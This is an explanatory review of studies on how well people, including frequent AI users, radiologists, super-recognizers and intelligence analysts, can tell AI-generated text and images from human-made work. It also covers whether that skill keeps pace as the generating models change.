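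False alarms varied too. Judge 2 wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles in the Claude batch, and Judge 1 wrongly flagged seven in the last batch. Across all five batches, the judges on average caught 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. If 5% of an editor's submissions were machine-made, a judge with those rates would be right in only about 45% of accusations.

Experience with the particular model seems to have mattered little. Judges 1, 3 and 4 caught at least 97% of Claude's articles even though they, like Judge 2, had never used it. In 2024, at least, models from different companies wrote similarly enough that someone who knew ChatGPT could recognize Claude's writing.

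### What the frequent users noticed

Frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into these categories, which Russell and colleagues had devised and checked on a sample by hand.

Both groups paid attention to vocabulary, but the unsuccessful judges treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial", "delve" and "tapestry". The unsuccessful judges expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, while frequent users knew that people make more. The unsuccessful judges also took a neutral tone as evidence of AI, which led them to accuse many journalists who were writing in the usual way.

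Other clues were the models' writing habits. They often used "not only" with "but also" and listed examples in threes. They ended with a cheerful summary, while human articles often ended abruptly. The experts quoted in a machine-generated article tended to sound like one another and like the rest of the article. Human reporters used "says" repeatedly, while the models tended to use "notes" or "explains". Someone named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only Judge 1 noticed.

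Some attempts at disguise made these habits more obvious. Judges mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so it could add more of the words it overuses. Humanizing disguised the vocabulary better but left other clues. For instance, the humanized articles often named real people, but called them "Dr." or "Prof." far more often than a journalist would.

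The same clues can also mislead judges. Vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations for false alarms, typically because a human writer had used a word like "delve". Judge 2 relied on such words more than the others did, which may be why that judge had trouble with text from Claude, whose characteristic words are different.

Judge 3 went wrong by treating contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing. This rule had worked for earlier models, but o1-pro used such language freely, so the rule now made its articles seem human. Judge 3 never mentioned formality in the second and third batches, but did so in 67% of explanations for o1-pro articles and 83% for humanized ones.

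### Why five judges do better than one

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Five judges who are nearly guessing, like the unsuccessful group with its 52.5% accuracy, would reach only about 55% by voting.

The frequent users' mistakes were fairly independent because they looked for different things. Judge 1 noticed names, Judges 2 and 3 watched for perfect grammar and lists of three, Judge 4 considered how an article flowed and how specific it was, and Judge 5 considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech. When o1-pro's informality fooled Judge 3, the other four could still use their own clues. Voting also protected the human writers, since no human article received three votes for being machine-generated.

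The only machine-generated article that most of the judges mistook for human writing was by o1-pro, about the search for a hidden planet beyond Neptune. It attributed its quotations to real astronomers and included skeptics' views, although it ended with "the human desire to uncover the unseen". The three judges who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little to object to. Judge 4 caught every o1-pro article, including this one, but was outnumbered.

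Voting makes detection worse when most judges share a misleading clue. If each of five independent judges catches 40% of machine articles, their majority will catch only 32%. A panel can therefore look almost perfect while its members get worse, then fail quickly once most of them miss more machine articles than they catch. Panels are also expensive for routine use. At the study's rate of about $2.80 per reading, a five-person verdict costs about $14 and takes roughly half an hour of combined time.

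### How the researchers found the judges

Russell and colleagues deliberately looked for the best judges they could find, although their study's title makes a claim about people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing. In a pilot with five people, one scored almost perfectly and the rest were close to chance. The researchers then recruited ten more people who, like the successful judge, used AI models often, had edited their output and had worked as writers or editors. The ten recruits were first tested on five articles that most of the pilot judges had got wrong. Five people got at least four right and went on to the full first batch, where four of them reached the required 90%.

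Only four of the ten frequent users qualified. The other six may still have been better than average, because the trial used unusually tricky articles. But we can't infer from the experiment how well a typical frequent user does, only how well some can. The selection also inflates the scores in the first batch, since nobody who scored below 90% on it could join the panel. The judges did just as well on the second and third batches, which are a fairer test, so their high scores on the first weren't just luck.

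The articles were also limited to polished American journalism, mostly under 1,000 words. Some appeared as late as December 2024, so a few of the "human" ones could contain AI edits, as Russell and colleagues acknowledge. The pilot included stories from Reddit, and the best judge caught 97% of the machine-made ones. But the paper also lists a 93% false-alarm rate for that judge, which would mean the judge called nearly everything machine-made. That column may instead give the share of human stories each judge accepted. In any case, the human stories were full of capital letters and abbreviations such as "u" for "you", which the researchers had not asked the model to imitate.

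The researchers also have ties to Pangram, which sells the only software detector in the study that matched the majority vote. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero gave them credits to use their products. Emi (2025) promoted the study on Pangram's website in *Pangram is the only AI detector that outperforms human experts*. Russell later co-wrote the company's *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Russell and Karpinska also worked with Pangram employees on a study of AI use in newspapers, according to the University of Maryland. Pangram also employs a scientist who did her doctorate under Iyyer. These ties matter more for the comparison with software than for the comparison between people, although a company that claims to beat human experts benefits if those experts perform well.

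### Other languages and ordinary readers

A larger study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, points the same way but is harder to interpret because it left out ordinary readers to find the upper limit of human ability. Its 19 judges, who averaged 87.6%, were six undergraduates, nine graduate students and four postdoctoral researchers. Even the undergraduates had already spent a year or two on research into detecting machine text.

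Most of their tasks were also easier than Russell's, because the judges compared texts in pairs. If all the tasks had used pairs, 87.6% correct would correspond to a d′ of about 1.6, or roughly 79% correct on single texts. Only two tasks used single texts. One judge scored 80% on summaries of Russian academic papers, and another scored 50.1% on Arabic tweets. The second judge called 31% of the human tweets in Levantine Arabic machine-made, but only 15% of GPT-4o's.

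Results for pairs ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia is difficult because models have seen so much of it in training. But 16 of the 21 results came from a single judge, so differences between languages could reflect differences between judges. Where several people judged the same Chinese texts, their scores differed by no more than three percentage points.

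Many of the clues resembled those in the American articles. Across languages, human texts contained more exact dates, names and figures, and they varied more in length and mood. New clues included missing cultural and religious references, and Chinese or Korean words in the middle of a Japanese answer. Machine texts also often had bullet points and bold type while human texts were plain blocks, but the human texts may have lost their formatting when the researchers collected them.

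The judges then rewrote the prompts to remove the faults they had noticed, and average accuracy fell to 72.5% on the 13 sets of texts they retested. For paired texts, that accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.85, around half the earlier figure. This seems to conflict with Russell's study, where humanizing failed against the majority vote, but much of the conflict disappears if we compare average hit rates instead. The average for Russell's judges also fell, from 93% in the first batch to 74% on humanized articles, although Judge 3 accounted for nearly all of that drop.

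Frequent users of AI have not always scored well at detecting its writing. The same multilingual study lists an earlier experiment in which six frequent users, none of them native English speakers, judged English texts by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. They scored between 41% and 94%. Frequent users may need a native reader's sense of ordinary prose to notice what is odd about a model's writing.

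Kalashnikova and colleagues tested a broader group of readers, who averaged only 59% accuracy and barely improved with practice. Each participant judged about 37 usable texts, but the learning effect was only 0.1–0.2%. Selecting reasons for their answers from an optional list made little difference to their accuracy. They tended to associate monotony and poor cohesion with AI, but poor cohesion is an unreliable sign because people write disjointed prose too.

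Frequent users may learn to detect AI writing because they know which texts a machine wrote, which lets them correct their mistakes. Reading more texts of unknown origin doesn't provide that feedback. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that explicit feedback helped people unlearn false beliefs about AI style. The idea that detection is a skill is older than ChatGPT. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players of an online game tried to find the sentence where a machine had taken over from a human writer. Their ability varied widely and improved over time. Recipes were slightly easier than stories or news, perhaps because players could check the steps against the list of ingredients.

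### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Russell's experiment with models released in 2026. The multilingual study, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a September paper on Amazon reviewers who accuse authors of using AI, relies on earlier work for its claim that people who write with AI every day can recognize AI-written non-fiction.

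Russell, Karpinska, Iyyer and Emi have since worked with others to test whether current AI models can identify the source of a text (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, *Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). The models did so very accurately, and their explanations give some idea of what a human reader might look for today. According to these explanations, GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude writes with dry wit, treats opposing views fairly and ends quietly. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, and still gives invented people the same few names.

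Some of this contradicts what the frequent users knew in 2024. Their guidebook associated specific facts with human writers and tidy, uplifting conclusions with machines. According to the models' explanations, Claude's opinion pieces are now full of accurate detail, and its stories end quietly. A reader who still followed the guidebook could mistake both for signs of a human author, as Judge 3 did with o1-pro's slang. Readers who edit the new models' drafts every week may already have learned to recognize the new habits, but no experiment has tested these readers.

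## What does research on perceptual expertise predict?

Someone who edits chatbot drafts every week learns in much the same way as a trainee radiologist. Both see many examples and know, or soon find out, what each one is. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades, and their findings suggest when people should become good at detecting machine-generated work and how long the skill should last.

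### How people learn to judge by eye

A trainee radiologist reads scans with a senior colleague who corrects mistakes immediately, and surgery or a biopsy later settles many of the diagnoses. Fingerprint examiners practice on pairs of prints whose origins their instructors know. Broken bones and fingerprint ridges look the same from one decade to the next, so what trainees learn in their first year still applies twenty years later.

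Face examiners compare photographs for police and courts. *Solving the Border Control Problem* describes an experiment in which examiners beat students on three tests of face matching. But they beat colleagues with no face-matching experience on only one of the three. The students may have tried less hard, so comparing experts with students can exaggerate what training achieves.

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses with very good hunches, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were often wrong. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

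For this to work, the situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to the truth. The person must also be able to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. A nurse can learn to see that a baby is falling ill because there are early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who picks stocks gets plenty of practice, but public information contains almost nothing that predicts an individual share price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the two conditions are linked, since experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

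Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the task matters as much as the person. Experts did well in fields such as livestock judging, astronomy, chess and photo interpretation, but badly in fields such as stockbroking, clinical psychology, college admissions and intelligence analysis. The fields where they did well tended to have stable material, repeated tasks and available feedback. Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

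### How source detection measures up

Valid cues for source detection exist, at least for a while. The bones in fake X-rays were too smooth, and chatbots in 2024 overused "delve". But these cues belong to particular generators, and a new version can remove or even reverse them, as one of Russell's judges discovered when o1-pro began to use slang. An X-ray or an essay doesn't change while an expert examines it, which Shanteau would count in the task's favor, but the signs of machine work change as generators do. In experiments with computer games, players do much worse when the meaning of the objects changes every few minutes. Generators change over months, which gives experts time to learn the cues but also time to become attached to them.

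Most people now get constant practice at looking at AI text and images, but feedback on their judgments is much harder to get. Suppose an editor receives 100 machine-written papers in a year. She rejects 40 on suspicion, and ten of those authors admit to using AI. The other 60 papers go on to review, and nobody tells her they were machine-written. She has caught 40% of the papers, but she was right in every case where she learned the truth. She can't learn from her false alarms either, because an innocent author's denial sounds just like a guilty one's.

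Kahneman and Klein give a more extreme example of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt his skill.

Feedback as selective as the editor's should make people overconfident. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, 125 people, including 36 super-recognizers, overestimated their ability to spot AI faces, according to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). Nobody has shown that selective memory of successes caused this overconfidence. But Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in any case, because people can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes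 from skill.

People who edit AI drafts do get reliable feedback, so they meet both conditions as long as they keep up with new models.

### Why the skill is narrow

Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when it covers some of a professional's tasks but not others, and they consider this normal. In an example close to source detection, they say that auditors who are expert at checking hard figures, such as money owed to a company, may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

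Radiologists likewise get training and feedback on disease, and they never learn from a patient's outcome whether the X-ray was real. They may have learned to ignore grain, contrast and other qualities that could reveal a synthetic image, because these seldom affect the diagnosis. This would explain why more years of practice didn't help radiologists spot fakes, although bone specialists had some advantage when the errors were in the bones.

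Natural talent carries over to new tasks somewhat better than training does. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, for example, super-recognizers outperformed ordinary people most on faces, less on bodies and least on buildings. Even on buildings, their advantage was a large 0.86 standard deviations, so they might well be better at spotting synthetic faces too.

### Super-recognizers and police officers

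Gray and colleagues tested this with 80 real faces and 80 made by StyleGAN3, a face generator from 2021. Before any training, super-recognizers caught 41% of the synthetic faces and had a d′ of 0.02, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary volunteers did much worse, with a d′ of −0.49.

A separate group of super-recognizers received the same short training as the ordinary volunteers. They saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged up to 20 faces with immediate feedback. After training, they detected 64% of the synthetic faces (d′ = 0.74), whereas the training had raised ordinary volunteers only to chance. When Gray and colleagues showed other participants a real and a synthetic face side by side, training raised super-recognizers' accuracy from 54% to 64% and ordinary volunteers' from 42% to 48%.

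Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognizers were already good at spotting flaws in AI faces, training on those flaws would help them less than others. The training helped them at least as much, which suggests that their natural advantage comes from something else. Dunn and colleagues propose that super-recognizers notice how average AI faces are. Generators tend to produce faces close to the average of their training data, while real faces are more distinctive. Ordinary viewers seem to mistake average faces for real ones because they look familiar.

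Greater care may explain some of the training effect, since trained super-recognizers spent 4.3 seconds on each face, compared with 2.2 for untrained ones. But *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 eye-tracking studies, found that realistic synthetic media remained hard to identify even when people inspected them closely.

Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) found no relationship between face-processing ability and deepfake video detection among members of the Berlin police, some of them super-recognizers. The officers judged single videos in one experiment and pairs in another, according to a summary on World Wide. Videos also contain movement, so the clues that help with a still portrait may matter less. Even with still faces, "some of the people who were best" were not super-recognizers, Dunn told PsyPost in *Why most people fail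 to spot AI-generated faces*. An agency that chose its deepfake screeners by testing their memory for faces would miss these people.

### A stable talent

If some people are better at picking out real faces, those who score well on a test should score well again when they retake it. Chow and colleagues built a test that shows 75 pairs of faces for 1.5 seconds each and asks participants to pick the real face in each pair. They gave it to 250 people and asked them to repeat it a week later. Among the first 100 who did, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70, which is high for such a short and difficult test.

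Scores had almost no correlation with participants' experience with AI (r = −0.03) or their confidence in their own ability (r = 0.08). The questionnaire measured general use of AI tools, including image generators. It didn't cover whether participants had studied AI faces for faults, which is closer to what Russell's successful judges did with text.

Chow and colleagues measured object recognition, the ability that did predict the scores, using invented objects that nobody had seen before. According to Vanderbilt University, this ability also predicts how well people find lung nodules in chest X-rays and recognize cancerous blood cells. But its correlation with the face scores was only about 0.2, and even after correction for measurement error, it accounted for only 14% to 23% of the differences between people.

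Scores on the test were also stable over one week with one generator. Chow and colleagues chose an early version of StyleGAN because faces from newer models would have left almost everyone guessing, making it impossible to tell good judges from bad ones. Their results can't show whether the people who were best at judging those faces would also be best at judging the next generation's.

A later experiment suggests that they might have some advantage. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, paired poor-quality webcam photographs with faces that GPT-4o had made in a similar style. Most observers could see a clear difference between the two kinds of face, but many thought the AI faces were the real ones. People with better object recognition were more likely to label them correctly. In the harder of the two versions, they also learned the correct labels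 faster, without being told whether they were right.

This helps explain the negative d′ scores among ordinary volunteers. Someone with a d′ of −1.5 and no bias is wrong 77% of the time, so reversing every answer would make them 77% accurate. Such a person already sees the difference and only needs to learn which kind of face is real, which a few labeled examples could teach in minutes.

### Thirty minutes with intelligence analysts

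*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* is the most careful test of brief training for professionals. Negar Kamali of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 32 analysts who worked for the US government. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lesson, and judged 40 more. The images came from a pool of 50 AI-generated images and 47 real photographs, mostly matched in subject and pose. The analysts made 2,544 usable judgments in total.

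The researchers divided the images into sets A and B. One group of analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw set B first. This design, called counterbalancing, lets researchers compare accuracy on the same images with and without training, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for an improvement in skill.

In the lesson, an expert showed examples of five kinds of fault: impossible anatomy, an overly polished style, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics, and cultural or historical mistakes. The expert also warned the analysts not to rely on any single clue. The lesson included real photographs with blemishes, such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

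Before the lesson, the analysts were right about 72% of the time, about as often as members of the public who had judged images from the same collection. Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute this mainly to a 14.2-point gain on real photographs; the 4-point gain on AI images was not significant.

However, their own regression results imply a smaller and quite different improvement. The table shows the average accuracy for each set of images, calculated from their published coefficients.

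| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, real photographs | 67% | 71% |
| Set A, AI images | 78% | 87% |
| Set B, real photographs | 61% | 63% |
| Set B, AI images | 77% | 84% |

On the same images, training added about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for AI images, or between 5 and 6 overall. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. The group that moved from set B to set A improved by 10 points, and the group that moved from A to B improved by 1. Both groups had the training, so the difference reflects set A being easier.

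The signal detection results in the same paper agree with the smaller figures. Because d′ rose by 0.36 and the criterion fell by 0.12, z(H) rose by 0.30 while z(F) fell by only 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from catching more fakes.

The lesson still seems to have worked. The rise in d′ was statistically significant, and analysts caught more fakes without wrongly flagging more real photographs. Practice could explain part of the rise, because no group judged both sets without training. Analysts with no background in digital forensics gained the most, rising from 62.7% to about 72%, close to where colleagues with more than a year of forensic experience had started. Those colleagues gained only 2 points. Each of these groups had only about ten people, but the pattern suggests that half an hour of good teaching can replace a fair amount of experience.

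The analysts' comments also became more specific. Before the lesson they tended to write things like "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". This specificity matters because analysts have to justify their conclusions to others.

### Training that also raises suspicion

Other courses have taught people to catch more fakes partly by making them more likely to call anything fake. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. The ordinary volunteers in Gray and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern. Their average d′ and criterion imply that they wrongly flagged about 51% of the real faces after training, up from 46% before, while super-recognizers' false alarms stayed at roughly 37%.

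The training that Chen and colleagues gave raises overall accuracy by more than seven points when half the faces are fake, but lowers it by almost four points when only 5% are.

The teaching method also matters. Kamali and colleagues discuss an experiment by Geissler and colleagues in which showing people examples of typical faults worked better than a game or practice with feedback. Bray and colleagues compared three simpler methods, including a list of advice with reminders. Participants scored around 60%, compared with 51% without training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

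Practice with feedback did worse than examples, but this need not contradict Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback, because their theory concerns skills that people build over months or years. In a session of a few minutes, an expert can point out a clue that learners might need hundreds of corrected guesses to find for themselves. In related work, *You shall not pass*, a study of how people screen for rare fake IDs, concludes that feedback improves face matching in some circumstances but not all.

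### How long training lasts

Few researchers have checked whether people keep what they learn. Neither Kamali's analysts nor Gray's volunteers took a later test. The best evidence comes from the DISCERN-AI course, described in the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). In experiments with more than 600 people, training raised participants' accuracy from below chance to above it without simply making them more skeptical. Gray and colleagues report that the benefit remained in a surprise test 20 days later.

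DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore false clues, such as smooth skin and smiles. It also teaches them that highly polished faces are more likely to be artificial and that distinctive, quirky ones are more likely to be real. Super-recognizers seem to notice something similar without training. This clue may outlast odd teeth and bad hairlines, because generated faces look average as a result of how the generator learns, not because of a drawing mistake. But it won't necessarily last. Gauthier's GPT-4o faces looked like bad webcam pictures, and most observers took them for real.

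Training can also stop being useful even if people remember it perfectly. In two studies of passport photographs, researchers blended two people's faces into one image, which could let both of them use the same passport. According to Gray and colleagues, training helped people detect the blends when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines. When another team removed those faults and taught people subtler signs, such as skin smoothness, training had no effect.

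AI images have lost many of their old faults in the same way. Scientific American lists an uncanny sheen, strange eyes and the occasional third ear among the signs that used to reveal that a face was AI-generated. The images in the analyst study came from versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly from 2024 or earlier, so its lesson about levitating chairs may already be out of date.

But newer generators don't always make fewer visible mistakes. Gray and colleagues suggest that their volunteers did badly because StyleGAN3 faces are more realistic than StyleGAN2 faces, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the StyleGAN3 faces had the more obvious flaws. The choice of images can matter as much as the version of the generator.

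The research therefore predicts that people can learn source detection quickly but will need retraining whenever the cues change. The evidence for quick learning is fairly good, at least for images. The need for retraining is mostly inferred from the passport studies and from what happened to individual judges such as Russell's, because no published experiment appears to have trained people on one generator and tested them on its successor. Such an experiment would show whether people learn something general about synthetic images or only the faults of one model.

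Renewing the skill should be easier than in most professions, because anyone with access to a model can make labeled examples. A journal could mix papers written by the latest models with papers published before 2022, ask its reviewers to sort them, and then tell the reviewers which were which. Reviewers would get feedback that they almost never get from real submissions, and the journal would learn each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Some of the model-written papers would need to be disguised as human work, because plain model output would make the exercise too easy.

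## Is experts' ability shrinking as models improve?

If a journal tested its reviewers in this way every year, it would also learn whether they were getting worse at detecting machine-generated work as models improved. No journal appears to have published results from such yearly tests, so the evidence has to come from experiments with other aims.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real content since January 2025. It illustrates the progress with four pictures that leading image generators made from the same prompt between 2022 and 2025. But the results it quotes from human judges are single measurements, such as people mistaking voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. These results show that detection is hard, but not whether it has become harder.

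### What a proper test would look like

The simplest useful experiment would have one panel of experts judge work by an older and a newer generator, mixed in random order with human work on the same topics. Because the panel would have a single false-alarm rate, any difference in d′ between the generators would come from their hit rates. If the experts wrongly flagged 20% of the human papers, and caught 80% of the older model's papers and 60% of the newer model's, d′ would be about 1.7 for the older model and 1.1 for the newer one.

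This would show whether the newer model's work is harder for today's experts to spot, but experts change too. To find out whether they are keeping up, researchers would have to recruit a new panel from the same profession every year or two and give it both old and new material. The table shows invented d′ values for two such panels.

| | Work by a 2024 model | Work by a 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
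| Experts tested in 2024 | 1.5 | did not exist yet |
| Experts tested in 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The experts improved by 0.6 while the models became harder to detect by the same amount, so both panels scored 1.5 on the newest model of their day. Comparing only those two scores would hide both changes.

Researchers also need fresh human-written samples for each test, because published articles end up in models' training data and judges may remember them. But anything written since 2022 could contain undisclosed AI text. Researchers could commission new work from people who write under observation, and reuse a few older human-written samples to see whether judges have become more suspicious of the same material.

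Sessions should be short, because Loth and colleagues found that readers' accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news texts and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". The panel also has to be fairly large. If eight experts each judged 20 papers from each generator, the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about 0.3, even if all their answers were independent.

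### Why scores from different years don't line up

Without such a test, a drop in accuracy between an old study and a new one is weak evidence that experts' ability is shrinking, because two panels judging models of similar age can differ by about as much. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, from 2023, eight experts judged abstracts with between 84% and 100% accuracy, depending on the format. In October 2026, eight urologists were about 53% accurate. But the eight spine-journal reviewers were also close to chance, and they judged abstracts by ChatGPT and Bard, models of roughly the same age as those in the 2023 study.

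A similar comparison of X-ray studies suggests that radiologists' ability to detect generated images has not changed. Tordjman's radiologists had a d′ of at least 1.35 on images by GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues' four radiologists had a d′ of 1.40 on images that OpenAI's newer GPT-image-2 made from written descriptions. The two studies used different radiologists, prompts and real X-rays, so this comparison is no more trustworthy than the comparison of abstracts.

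The choice of human work for comparison can change detection scores considerably, even with the same judges and generator. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 people pairs of songs, each with one song by an independent artist and one made with the music generator Suno. Listeners who picked one song as the AI's were right 53% of the time for random pairs and 66% for pairs that sounded alike.

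Measured accuracy also depends on which answers raters can choose from. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters chose among five degrees of AI involvement and were right 19% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They rated 17 of the 30 entirely AI-generated texts as a mixture of human and AI writing. Those answers were counted as errors, but many of them might have been correct if the only options had been "human" and "AI".

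### Ordinary readers and successive language models

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 with its successor, GPT-3. It is one of the oldest such comparisons and the closest to a proper test. The researchers gave both models the same prompts for stories, local news and recipes, and mixed each model's texts with the same 50 human texts of each type. They assigned each of 780 American crowd workers to one model and one type of text, and each worker read five passages of about 100 words.

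Readers' accuracy was 57.9% for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. The published results imply that readers correctly identified about 48% of GPT-2 texts and 36% of GPT-3 texts, while the share of the same human texts they mistook for machine-written rose from about 30% to 35%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore fell from about 0.46 to zero. Confidence did not fall with it, as both groups said they were "definitely" right on about half of their answers.

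Part of the problem was that the readers had an outdated idea of how machines write. They commented on spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as on content, and one wrote that "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up". When Clark and colleagues showed new groups three practice texts with answers and explanations before the test, accuracy on GPT-3 rose to 55%. A few minutes of practice recovered over half of the accuracy lost between the two models, although the gain was not significant for any single type of text.

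Zhao and colleagues found a similar fall from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-5, but newer models are not always harder to spot. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that readers of news texts rated GPT-3.5 slightly more human-like than GPT-4o (0.463 versus 0.498, where 1 means "machine"), though the margins of error overlap. Loth and colleagues included both models among six that readers rated about the same. The two papers use such similar measures that they may share data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

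Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, compared more models at once. In January 2025, 403 Japanese adults read eight comments on government policy, one written by a person and seven by different AI systems. For each comment, they could answer that it was by AI, answer that it was by a human, or say they were unsure.

| Text by | Share of readers who said "AI" |
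|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 33.3% |
| Gemini | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% |
| A person | 47.9% |
| Perplexity | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% |

Zaitsu and colleagues found that readers suspected the human text more often than four of the AI texts. They write that only 31.5% of readers recognized the human text as human, but their table gives 45.2%, and 31.5% is their figure for Claude. They conclude that more advanced models deceive people more easily, because o1 fooled more readers than the older GPT-4o and left readers more confident in their answers.

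However, the readers saw only one text by each model, so that particular comment may have convinced them, rather than the model's general ability. When the researchers measured grammar and phrasing in 50 texts by each model, o1's were no closer overall to human writing than GPT-4o's.

### Eight urologists and three current models

Most of these judges were ordinary readers. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) showed doctors abstracts written by three current models. The researchers chose 15 urology papers from 2025 and 2026, removed the titles and authors' names, and gave the text to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in late April 2026. Each model wrote a new abstract for each paper, using the same instructions and the settings an ordinary subscriber would get.

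Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, then read all 60 abstracts, 15 published and 45 written by the models. They labeled each one "human", "AI" or "unsure", and rated their confidence and the abstract's quality. The researchers excluded the 14 "unsure" answers, which left 466.

| Abstracts by | Called AI | d′ | Quality rating (out of 5) | Numerical values per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
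| The papers' authors | 37.6% | | 3.52 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 | 3.48 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 | 3.50 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 3.21 | 66 |

The urologists called Claude's abstracts AI-generated about as often as they did the human ones, so they essentially couldn't tell them apart. They were a little better with the other two models. Each d′ has a margin of error of at least 0.3, so only GPT-5.5's abstracts were clearly distinguishable from human work.

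Nobody knows for certain why Claude's abstracts were the hardest to detect. Hack and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source, which may have made them seem mechanical and could also explain their lower quality ratings. Claude's and Gemini's abstracts both resembled the published ones in number count and quality ratings. The urologists still detected Gemini's somewhat more often than Claude's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

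The urologists mostly said they suspected AI when an abstract was generic or lacked concrete clinical detail. But they most often caught the model that supplied the most numbers, so their explanations don't settle the question.

Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy across all the answers. They were right 61% of the time when they felt extremely confident and about 50% of the time at the next two confidence levels down. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so a vote among them would have helped little.

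Two things make the study's results less certain. Human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and the models' from 241 to 377, so an unusually short or long abstract was probably human, which would have made detection easier. Any AI editing in the published abstracts would have made it harder.

The main statistical comparisons are also difficult to interpret. Hack and colleagues compared the shares of AI and human abstracts that the urologists recognized. A panel that leans toward answering "human" will do better on human abstracts however well it can tell the two apart. When the researchers left out one urologist, who had given nine of the 14 "unsure" answers, two of the three comparisons became significant. The direct comparison between Claude and GPT-5.5 avoids the problem of a bias toward "human" and was significant (p = 0.038).

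In a similar study of ear, nose and throat research, twenty clinicians were right only 44.7% of the time. Claude was again among the models they most often took for human, while Grok was by far the easiest to spot. Unlike participants in the other study, they mistook human abstracts for AI-generated ones more often than the reverse. Hack led both studies and used almost the same design, although Hack and colleagues describe them as independent.

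The urology study's results show that detection depends on the model, but they can't show a decline in experts' ability because all three models came from the same period. To test for a decline, the study would have needed abstracts by an older model.

### Better image generators and newer ones

In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas compared five image generators in April 2025. They showed 104 people, most of whom did not work with visual media, 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants classified 63.7% of the 50 images correctly, though the abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share of AI images they recognized. They recognized 68% of the AI images and mistook 41% of the photographs for AI images.

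The table lists the generators by their position in GenAI Arena, a public ranking, from best to worst.

| Generator | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | −0.32 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | 0.88 |
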